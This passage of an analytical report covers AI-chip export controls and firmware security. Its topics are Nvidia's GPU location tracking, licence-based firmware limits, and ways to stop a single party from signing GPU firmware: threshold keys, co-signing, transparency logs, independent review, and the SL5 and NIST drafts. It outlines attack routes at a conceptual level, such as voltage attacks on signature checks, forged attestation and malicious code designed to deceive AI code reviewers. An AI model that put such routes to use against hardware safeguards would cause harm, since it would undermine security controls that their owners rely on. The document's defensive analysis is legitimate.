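The agreement became less voluntary on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, that its code is open source and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. The tool infers location from server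 data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia made the announcement under heavy pressure. US officials were investigating one of its customers, Singapore-based Megaspeed, over smuggling, and three days after the announcement senators questioned Huang at a hearing on export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces his testimony. Nvidia can impose the requirement without changing the firmware, by refusing to supply neoclouds that do not comply. However, a smuggler can uninstall the software. Nvidia would then know that some GPUs had stopped reporting, but not where they were, and the GPUs would keep working.

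Nvidia's sales in China have shrunk. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although the US government still allows H200 sales case by case. US export policy and China's wish for its own chips probably explain most of the decline, so it is hard to say how much the backdoor dispute contributed.

### Licences in firmware

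Petrie and Aarne describe a control that would affect a GPU that had gone silent. Modified firmware for existing accelerators could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, without which the accelerator would stop operating. One plausible version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer writes firmware that contains a regulator's public key, signs it and releases it.
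2. The owner installs it. The chip raises its minimum version, so that nobody can go back to a release without the limit.
3. The chip sends the regulator a random number and a signed report of its identity and firmware.
4. The regulator looks at evidence of how the owner has used the chip. If satisfied, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and grants an allowance, say 720 hours.
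5. The firmware checks the licence, counts the hours and stops the chip when they run out.

In symbols, the chip runs only while

Verify(K_R, (chip, r, A), signature) succeeds, and u ≤ A

where K_R is the regulator's public key, r the random number, A the allowance and u the hours used so far. Naming the chip stops one owner from sharing a licence with another, and the random number stops anyone from using an old licence twice.

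The counter u is hard to protect. If it resets to zero when the chip loses power, the owner can restart the chip and use the same 720 hours again. The chip could require a new licence after every restart, but then each reboot would depend on the regulator's service. It could store the count in flash memory, but an owner might copy the old contents back. It could also record the count by blowing fuses, which can't be reversed, but a chip has a limited number of them. A full version of Petrie and Aarne's system, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, includes accurate timekeeping for similar reasons. Existing GPUs may lack a clock that is protected from tampering by their owners.

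The evidence in step 4 would let a regulator renew licences only for developers who had kept to an agreed limit, rather than just switch chips on or off. Petrie and Aarne suggest running verification software on the host processors, inside protected environments that can attest to what they ran. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building tools that record how a developer trained a model. The records would be only as reliable as the host's attestation, which Shen and Qin forged on one generation of AMD processors.

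Even a government with capable engineers could not build this without the manufacturer, which holds the signing key and keeps its designs secret. Petrie and Aarne note that the manufacturer does not have to be the main chip designer, because several companies make components for each accelerator. For example, a limit in the network card could obstruct training across thousands of GPUs but still let a single server work. In many AI servers, Nvidia makes that card too.

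Firmware updates are attractive because they are faster to deploy than new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build new security hardware into all the leading chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. That is 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, whereas a firmware update could reach cooperative owners in weeks or months.

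The obvious problem is that a smuggler with a working GPU has every reason to refuse the update and can keep using an old driver. The manufacturer could install the limit at the factory on all new GPUs, and newer software could require the new firmware, but neither measure would disable a GPU already running in China.

Owners whose chips do have the limit might remove it with a voltage attack on the signature check, or through a flaw in the signed firmware, as hobbyists did with Nvidia's mining cards. A state with a thousand restricted GPUs would have more money, better laboratories and a stronger motive than those hobbyists. Auditors would also struggle to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip did only what its developers said, which matters a great deal if the owner is a foreign government.

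### Should anyone have this power?

Usage controls could be more precise than export bans. A ban covers everyone in a country, including hospitals and universities, and does nothing about a chip once a smuggler has it. A licence could apply to one chip and one kind of use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, American companies might be able to sell more of them without giving up the security aims behind the bans.

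A stronger argument for such demands is that they could help enforce international agreements. Suppose two rival states both believe that a certain kind of AI training is too dangerous. Neither will hold back if it suspects the other is continuing in secret, since stopping alone would leave it weaker and hardly reduce the danger. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers, so chip controls are one of the few ways a promise to stop could be made credible. Supporters can add that vendors already have the power to sign restrictive firmware, and that a public scheme would at least put rules around that power.

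Opponents can reply that, with licences, GPUs stop working unless somebody keeps approving them. Today, a vendor that wanted to disable a customer's GPUs would have to sign a malicious update and get it onto every machine, and the customer could block it by refusing updates or disconnecting from the internet. Under a licence scheme, those same precautions would cause the GPUs to stop working.

An attacker could stop GPUs without the firmware key by taking the licensing service offline. If 100,000 GPUs have 30-day licences that expire evenly through the month, and each renews on its last day, a three-day outage stops 10,000 of them. With seven-day licences, which stop smuggled GPUs sooner, the same outage stops about 43,000. If the GPUs instead renewed halfway through each licence, an outage shorter than 15 days (or three and a half days with seven-day licences) would stop none of them. However,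 a GPU diverted just after renewal would run for the full licence period.

Someone who stole the licensing key could grant unlimited licences to smugglers but could not switch off anyone else's GPUs. A remote "stop" command would let the thief do that too, which is a good reason to leave it out. Petrie and Aarne's full design does include a way to disable an accelerator permanently, but physical tampering would trigger it. A false alarm would still destroy an expensive chip.

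A government that controls the licensing service could defeat early renewal by ordering the service to reject every application from a country during a trade dispute. That country's licensed GPUs would all stop within a month, without any theft or malicious code. An insider could do the same to one company by rejecting its applications. Extortionists like Lapsus$, who told Nvidia to release an update, could make a more damaging threat. If the US could demand such a system from Nvidia, other governments could demand their own as a condition of sale.

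Reber's argument against single points of control is strong against licences but much weaker against location checks, which can report a missing chip but can't shut it down. People often treat the two as the same policy in public debate, and the Chinese regulator did so in its complaint.

### Signing authority between rival states

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification built into AI chips. To guard against abuse, they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and Aarne similarly want a system that accepts an update only if a minimum number of named parties have authorised it.

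Neither safeguard offers much protection if the chip's designer can sign new firmware that bypasses it. A state that relied on a rival's chips would also need a way to revoke the designer's signing authority. Whether it could do so depends on what replaces that authority.

An agreement between the US and China could cover American GPUs in Chinese data centres. If China revoked Nvidia's key and nothing replaced it, the GPUs would keep their present firmware permanently, including any flaws found later. If China replaced it with its own key, China could remove the limits on the GPUs. If the new key belonged to the US government, China would gain nothing. The remaining option is to require both governments to sign new firmware.

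Joint control prevents either side from changing the firmware secretly, but it also lets each side veto repairs. If Chinese engineers discovered a flaw that let them exceed the agreed limit, China would have no reason to report it, and if the US found it too, China could refuse to sign the fix. American officials might likewise delay the repair of a flaw that their spies were using. The agreement would need a rule for this in advance, for instance that GPUs without a critical fix after 30 days no longer count as verified. The two sides could then inspect those GPUs, replace them or turn them off. This seems workable only if both states want the agreement to survive.

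Joint control is probably impossible for GPUs already in use, because their fuses appear to commit them to Nvidia's key. Nvidia could release firmware that required a second signature for future updates, but it could also sign another release without that requirement. China would have to rely on its physical possession of the machines, which would let it block all updates. Inspectors could then use attestation to confirm that the firmware had not changed. But Nvidia also certifies the attestation keys, so this would satisfy China only if it trusted Nvidia not to fake the results.

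Revoking a signing key also does not remove any function a designer may have hidden in a chip's circuits or permanent code, where later signatures have no effect. Baker and colleagues list research needed to address this risk, including a method for scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its published design, and open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot that leading chip companies would have to adopt. These measures would not help with the GPUs in today's data centres, and Baker and colleagues say states may need to replace some of them.

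The main proposal is to avoid relying on the chip designer's signature alone. On-chip features are one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. Two other layers use network taps between chips and sensors that measure things like power use, all on separate devices that both sides have vetted. States could add some versions of these to existing data centres. An American company's firmware key would give it no control over a power meter that Chinese and American engineers had built together, and the meter could not switch anything off.

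The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They think the human layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on the human layers.

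## Proposals to stop a single signer from changing firmware

An AI developer that buys GPUs faces a milder version of the problem that rival states face. It probably trusts the vendor, but a stolen key, a bribed employee or a secret court order at the vendor could still lead to malicious firmware on every GPU it owns. Engineers have several ways to divide the power to sign firmware or at least make misuse easier to notice.

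| Safeguard | How it works | Who has to adopt it | Possible on GPUs already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvers | The vendor's signing device works only after two or more people agree | Vendor | Yes |
| Threshold signing | Several custodians hold shares of the key, and nobody holds all of it | Vendor and any outside custodians | Yes |
| Co-signing | The chip requires signatures from both vendor and owner | Vendor and owner | Mostly no |
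| Transparency log | A public record lists every release | Vendor, log operators and customers | Yes, if customers do the checking |
| Independent review | Outside experts examine the source code | Vendor and reviewers | Yes |
| Testing before installation | The owner tries each release on spare machines | Owner | Yes |

### Several approvers for one key

Requiring several approvers is probably the cheapest of these changes. The vendor keeps its key in an HSM and configures the HSM to refuse any request that fewer than two people have approved. A release then goes through these steps:

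1. The build system compiles the firmware and computes its hash.
2. Two approvers, each with their own smart card, check that the hash belongs to the release they expect.
3. Both authorise the request, and the HSM signs the hash.
4. Somebody outside the team compares the HSM's records with the list of official releases.

Requiring two people to approve a firmware change stops an attacker who has bribed or impersonated one employee, but not an attacker who has recruited two. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duty among staff, which makes collusion harder.

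The scheme also depends on the HSM's settings. An administrator who can change the required number of approvers from two to one can defeat it alone, so changing the settings should need two people as well. The HSM runs its own firmware, signed by its maker, and a flaw there could expose the whole key. Customers can't check any of these arrangements from outside, because a signature looks the same whether one person or two approved it.

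### Splitting the key

With threshold signing, the complete key does not have to exist in any one place. RSA shows how this can work. As described earlier, the signer computes s = m^d mod n, where m is the padded hash and d the secret exponent. Suppose the vendor chooses three numbers that add up to d, gives one to each of three custodians and destroys d. Each custodian raises m to the power of their own number, and somebody multiplies the results:

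m^d₁ × m^d₂ × m^d₃ = m^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = m^d (mod n)

The product is an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no changes. This version requires all three custodians to sign. To let any two of them sign, the vendor can split d three times, once for each pair, into two numbers that add up to d, and give one number to each member of the pair. Each custodian then holds two numbers, one from each of their pairs, and can't work out d from them.

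If a signing key is split between custodians in two places, an intruder has to break into both, whereas one flaw in an HSM could reveal an undivided key. The custodians could work for different companies, which would also protect customers from the vendor's own management.

Splitting an existing signing key among custodians is hard to verify because the vendor has already held the whole key. The vendor would have to destroy every backup of the private key, and outsiders could not confirm that it had. Custodians can generate a new key in shares from the start, but GPUs already in use would reject firmware signed with it unless their fuses already contain the new key's hash.

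Standards for threshold signing are also unfinished. NIST (2026) lists a 2025 call for multi-party threshold schemes among its current drafts. Some vendors may adopt hash-based signatures to protect against quantum computers. These would complicate threshold signing, because every custodian would have to agree on which one-time keys the group had already used.

### How much the extra custodians help

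Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance, p, of compromising any one custodian, and that each compromise is independent of the others. A single signer then fails 5% of the time. A two-of-three scheme fails only if the attacker compromises exactly two custodians or all three:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.7125% + 0.0125% ≈ 0.7%

Requiring all three custodians to sign would reduce the risk to 0.0125%, but any one of them could then delay an urgent fix. If each custodian is unreachable 5% of the time, signing would be delayed about 14% of the time under a three-of-three scheme, 5% with a single signer and about 0.7% under a two-of-three scheme. A two-of-three scheme is therefore better than a single signer for both security and availability.

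These figures assume that the custodians' risks are independent. Suppose all three use the same signing software, and 2 percentage points of each one's 5% risk come from flaws in that software. An attacker who exploits such a flaw compromises all three at once. The two-of-three scheme then fails about 2.3% of the time, more than three times as often as before, even though each custodian's risk is still 5%.

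A single court order can similarly compel all the custodians if they work for one company. A 1% chance of such an order raises the risk from about 0.7% to 1.7%. Putting custodians in different companies and countries reduces this risk, though allied governments might co-operate.

The most serious problem is custodians approving firmware they haven't inspected. If they sign whatever hash the build system shows them, they provide no protection against an attacker who controls that system. If an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining that control, the scheme fails at least 5% of the time, however many custodians it has.

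Inspection helps, but custodians also have to inspect independently. If two custodians each notice malicious code half the time and examine it separately, a quarter of malicious releases get past both. If they rely on the same scanning tool, both will probably miss the same code, so about half get through. Thiergart and colleagues warn of malicious code designed to deceive AI code reviewers, which is a reason not to give every custodian the same AI model.

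Custodians can protect themselves from a compromised build system by compiling the source code on their own machines and comparing hashes of the resulting firmware. This requires a reproducible build, which always produces identical firmware from the same source. An attacker would then have to compromise several build systems or change the source code, where a reviewer might notice the change.

### Double signing on Nvidia's DRIVE

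All the methods described so far produce one signature, and customers have to trust the people who control it. Co-signing gives the customer a separate key and requires the chip to check both signatures. Nvidia already does something close to this on DRIVE, its computing platform for cars.

NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* describes two pieces of DRIVE firmware that carry two RSA signatures. One is MB1, which runs early in start-up, and the other runs on the processor that manages booting and power. Nvidia signs both, and so does the manufacturer that builds DRIVE into its product. The device validates the firmware with the manufacturer's key and with Nvidia's. In general, a chip with this kind of rule accepts an image only if

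Verify(K_V, image, signature_V) and Verify(K_O, image, signature_O) both succeed

where K_V is the vendor's public key and K_O the other party's. As in the acceptance rule for a single signer, the chip also has to compare each key with a stored hash.

On DRIVE, a new MB1 needs both Nvidia's signature and the manufacturer's, so an attacker who steals one key still can't install it without the other. On Supermicro's BMCs, any one of three keys is enough, so each extra key gives an attacker another target.

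DRIVE is good evidence that double signing is practical, because Nvidia has had to build it, document it and support customers who use it. Signing need not be much work for the manufacturer either, because one signed header can cover up to eight files of firmware that the manufacturer signs itself. The header lists each file's hash, version and anti-rollback level.

In this example, the car's owner holds neither key, and nothing shows that the second signer inspects the firmware. Nvidia delivers the two pieces of firmware as finished binaries, so the manufacturer can test them but can't easily read them. The manufacturer's signature protects best against a thief who has Nvidia's key, because the manufacturer should notice a release that Nvidia never announced. It protects much less against malicious code in an official Nvidia release.

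### What a data-centre GPU would need

To do the same for its owner, a data-centre GPU would need at least five things:

- fuses or other protected storage for a hash of the owner's key;
- permanent code that refuses firmware without both signatures;
- room for a second key and signature in the driver's message to the FSP, which currently carries one of each;
- spare key slots, so that an owner who loses a key, or sells the GPU, does not leave it impossible to update; and
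- an attestation report that identifies the owner's key, so that a tenant can see who approved the firmware.

GPUs already sold cannot fully adopt co-signing because their permanent code cannot be changed to require a second signature. Nvidia could put the second check in updatable firmware, but Nvidia, or anyone who stole its key, could remove the check by signing a release without it.

Empty slots would also need protection, because Shen and Qin used one in their attack on AMD's EPYC Milan. If a buyer did not want to co-sign, the factory would have to lock the unused slots permanently, or an attacker could claim them.

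Requiring the owner's signature would complicate repairs. When an owner returns a faulty board, Nvidia may need to run diagnostic firmware that the owner has never signed. A service mode that skipped the owner's signature would avoid this problem, but an attacker would look for a way to turn it on.

In a cloud, the provider owns the GPUs and would hold the second key. Tenants would be safer if someone stole Nvidia's key, but they would still have to trust the provider not to sign firmware carelessly.

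Owners could get some of the benefit sooner. The owner-signed list on Microsoft's Cerberus chip already serves as a second approval. Nvidia could let owners set a similar list on the external controller that protects the flash memory on some GPU boards. That would cover the FSP's updatable firmware but not the GSP firmware, which normally ships with the driver.

### Public logs of releases

A transparency log doesn't prevent anyone from signing malicious firmware, but it makes doing so secretly much harder. It could work as follows:

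1. The vendor sends the hash of each new release to a public log that accepts additions but not deletions.
2. The log returns a short proof that the hash is in it.
3. The vendor distributes the proof with the firmware.
4. The device, or the customer's attestation software, rejects firmware that has no valid proof.
5. The vendor and others watch the log for releases they do not recognise.

The proof is short because the log arranges its hashes in a tree, where each pair of hashes produces the one above it. To connect one release to the top of the tree, a verifier needs about log₂ N other hashes, where N is the number of releases. For a log of a million releases, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 256 bits.

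A thief who uses a stolen key must then either leave the firmware out of the log, so that verifiers reject it, or add it where the vendor can see it. A log would also address a weakness in Nvidia's attestation that lets Nvidia give one customer a special list of approved hashes. The customer's software could require every hash on the list to appear in the public log, without any change to the GPU.

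The log operator could cheat by showing different versions of the log to different customers. The usual defence is to have several independent organisations compare and sign the log's top hash. Web browsers rely on public logs for website certificates, so the method works on a large scale.

However, the hash of a malicious release looks like any other. If Nvidia published a back door as a routine update, the log would preserve evidence for a later investigation but would not warn anyone beforehand. A log also does little to protect a customer who never checks it, or whose device accepts firmware without proof that it was logged.

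### Independent review under S.A.F.E.

Someone has to read firmware code to find out what it does. The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) programme, which began in 2023, arranges for outsiders to review data-centre hardware and firmware. A vendor chooses an approved reviewer, the reviewer examines the product, and the programme publishes the report. The reviews are meant to continue as the product changes.

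S.A.F.E. deliberately has no pass mark, according to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes the review service of Keysight, a test equipment company. A S.A.F.E. report confirms that a competent review took place and lists the findings. Buyers must decide whether those findings are acceptable.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of requirements that reviewers check devices against. Production firmware must have post-quantum signatures and rollback protection, and a root of trust must measure it for attestation. The root of trust must also resist physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer documents whether it is still secure. One category covers business processes. A rule about signing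 keys would seem to fit there, but the article's examples don't include one.

A good reviewer might well have found Supermicro's flawed update check, since the mistake was in the code's logic and Binarly found it without the vendor's help. Review is also the only safeguard in the table that gives an outsider a good chance of finding a back door the vendor put in deliberately.

Firmware source code review has two gaps. A review of one version doesn't cover the next, and vendors often release firmware faster than anyone can study it thoroughly. The reviewed source code may also differ from the firmware that customers receive. A reviewer can close the second gap by building the firmware from source and publishing its hash, which customers can compare with their attestation reports. The vendor can still sign different firmware, but customers who make the comparison will notice.

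### Testing before release to an isolated network

Owners can act without waiting for vendors by testing each update before it reaches important machines. On a network with no outside connection, the process could be:

1. Staff download the release on a separate machine and check its signature and published hash.
2. They carry it to a few test servers, which hold no valuable data.
3. They run normal workloads for a fixed period and look for crashes, unexpected network traffic and changes in the attestation report.
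4. Two people approve the release, and staff carry it to the isolated network.

Testing an update on a few servers before installing it widely prevents many ordinary failures, such as an update that stops servers from starting. Waiting also gives other customers time to discover problems. But this approach is weak against a patient attacker, whose firmware can behave normally until a certain date or activate only on certain chips. If it activates on one GPU in a thousand, a test on 20 GPUs has about a 2% chance of including an affected GPU.

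The isolation may help more than the test. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most valuable models in "Weight Enclaves", parts of an isolated network with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At 1 megabit per second, copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, even if malicious firmware controlled every GPU inside. The device that enforces the limit must not depend on the same firmware signer as the GPUs, or one stolen key could compromise both. The limit would not stop malicious firmware from sabotaging a model or destroying the hardware.

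Delaying a firmware update is also less dangerous on an isolated network than in a public cloud, because outsiders can't easily reach a flaw that the owner has not yet fixed.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI labs, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and several of its additions concern firmware:

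| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9) | Accelerators verify their start-up and record measurements for attestation |
| SI-7(10) | Accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |
| SI-7(15) | Accelerators check signatures on all code, including the small programs that make up an AI workload |
| IA-3 | Accelerators prove their identity and firmware to others before they exchange data |
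| SR-5(2) | The lab tests a sample of accelerators, including whether they reject unsigned firmware |
| SR-6 | The lab continuously assesses its suppliers' security and trustworthiness |
| SA-21 | The lab ensures that suppliers screen staff with access to critical components |

Thiergart and colleagues explain that firmware needs this protection because it implements all the other security features. Anyone who can change it can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer's signing key, but no control in the draft mentions who holds that key, how many people must approve its use or what happens if somebody steals it, and neither does the appendix of open questions.

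Some of the draft's controls nearly address the risk of a single signer changing firmware. SR-6 could lead a lab to ask Nvidia about custody of its signing keys, and SA-21 could cover the employees who approve signatures. AC-3(2) requires two people for sensitive operations and suggests splitting cryptographic secrets between them, but its guidance emphasises the lab's models and the keys that protect them, not a supplier's firmware key. The draft also requires two network encryptors from different suppliers at each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic, but it does not apply this principle to firmware signatures.

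As a result, a lab could meet every control in the draft and still have GPUs that accept any firmware signed with Nvidia's key. The network's isolation would limit the damage malicious firmware could do. Co-signing would be compatible with SI-7(10) because co-signed firmware still has the manufacturer's signature.

The omission may be temporary. This version of the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a vendor could change its approval process much faster. But adding a second key slot to a GPU does take years, so it belongs in this version by the draft's criterion.

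### What NIST recommends

NIST's general guidance on firmware is older. The May 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) covers GPUs, network cards, BMCs and power supplies. NIST (2018) released the final version a year later.

The draft distinguishes authentication, which shows that firmware came from a legitimate source, usually the manufacturer, from authorisation, which is permission to install it, usually from the owner. Requiring both resembles co-signing, but an administrator can give the owner's permission by logging in, as can somebody physically present at the machine. The chip does not have to check an owner's signature, so an attacker with the vendor's key and an administrator's password can satisfy both conditions.

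NIST also recommends planning for a stolen signing key. A device can use a hierarchy of keys, or replace its stored public keys as part of an update. The draft notes that replaceable keys make recovery possible but give an attacker something to tamper with. Where the keys can't change, NIST encourages designers to make the device withstand disclosure of the signing key. Requiring a second signature would be one way to do that, though the draft doesn't propose it.

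NIST's newer draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), ranks attacks on firmware "among the most significant threats" and recommends a hardware root of trust as a defence. It leaves most supply-chain and personnel questions to a related project and does not discuss custody of signing keys. It recommends human approval for critical actions, but its examples are about releasing AI models. The same rule would make sense for firmware updates.

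The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the guidance is voluntary for private companies but could later become part of government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. A sentence about key custody in the final version might therefore have more effect than the guidance's voluntary status suggests.

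### FAARM and the missing signature check

Some GPUs do not yet require even one valid signature on their firmware. In an attack called MOLE, researchers replaced the firmware on the microcontroller inside Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in mobile devices. The driver loaded that firmware from an ordinary file without checking its signature. An attacker who controlled the operating system could steal protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second or change an AI model's answers.

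*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes that the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, verify the vendor's signature and the version number, copy the firmware to the microcontroller and lock the memory so that the driver cannot alter the firmware afterwards.

Hasan tested the idea in a software emulation, not on a real GPU. Over 100 runs, verification took an average of 1.34 milliseconds and locking took 0.22, for a total of 1.56 milliseconds. That is less than 2% of the 100 milliseconds or more that a GPU typically needs to start. The prototype blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 to load an old version.

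These results show that the logic works, but not that it would withstand an attack on real hardware, where the lock depends on features that some chips lack. The version rule also needs a small correction, because it accepts only firmware newer than the last version it accepted. A device that reloads its firmware at every start would therefore reject the version it last ran.

FAARM would bring Mali GPUs closer to Nvidia's present position, but both would remain vulnerable to a stolen signing key. Hasan assumes that the vendor's private keys stay safe in offline HSMs. Someone with a stolen key could sign malicious firmware with a higher version number, and FAARM would verify it, install it and lock it in place. The timing results still support co-signing, because a second verification would add only about 13 milliseconds to start-up even if it took ten times as long on a real chip.

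### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that extra signers slow down emergency fixes. In its advice on dual authorisation, NIST warns about situations that need an immediate response. But signing takes minutes, and an owner who already tests updates can sign when the tests finish. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, the server maker took ten days to prepare its package, so the owner's signature would have added little to the total time. A two-of-three scheme also works when one custodian is absent.

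Designers could also let either the vendor or the owner block a dangerous firmware version alone, but require both to sign new firmware. A thief with one key might then try to block every version, so the chip should refuse to block the last working one. An emergency override that let one party install new code would be a mistake, because that party could then change the firmware alone.

Vendors can argue, with good evidence, that owners will look after keys badly. Hackers stole MSI's keys, and Clevo published its own by accident. But if a chip requires both signatures, a thief with the owner's key still needs the vendor's, so a careless owner is no more exposed to malicious firmware than today. Losing the key is the bigger danger, because the owner could no longer install security fixes. Large cloud companies can manage that risk by keeping spare keys in separate places. A small university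 laboratory might reasonably decline to co-sign, or pay someone else to hold the key.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to most of the proposals. A log reveals only hashes and release dates, and DRIVE manufacturers sign firmware without having its source code. But independent review requires the vendor to show its code to outsiders. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, but each reviewer gives intruders another place to steal the code from. A vendor could limit this risk by having reviewers work on its premises and start with the small part of the firmware that checks signatures.

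The hardest objection to answer is that chips take a long time to design. Thiergart and colleagues stress that buyers have to request security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. According to Semiconductor Engineering, adding security to finished chips is expensive when it is possible at all. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take one to four years, so work starting in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach its standard by 2028 or 2029, so co-signing might arrive too late even if Nvidia agreed to it now.

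Nvidia also has little reason to accept a second key, which would reduce its control over its own products, unless large customers insist. Without waiting for a new chip, those customers could start with a contract that requires two approvers for every firmware signature, a public log of releases and prompt notice of any suspected key theft.
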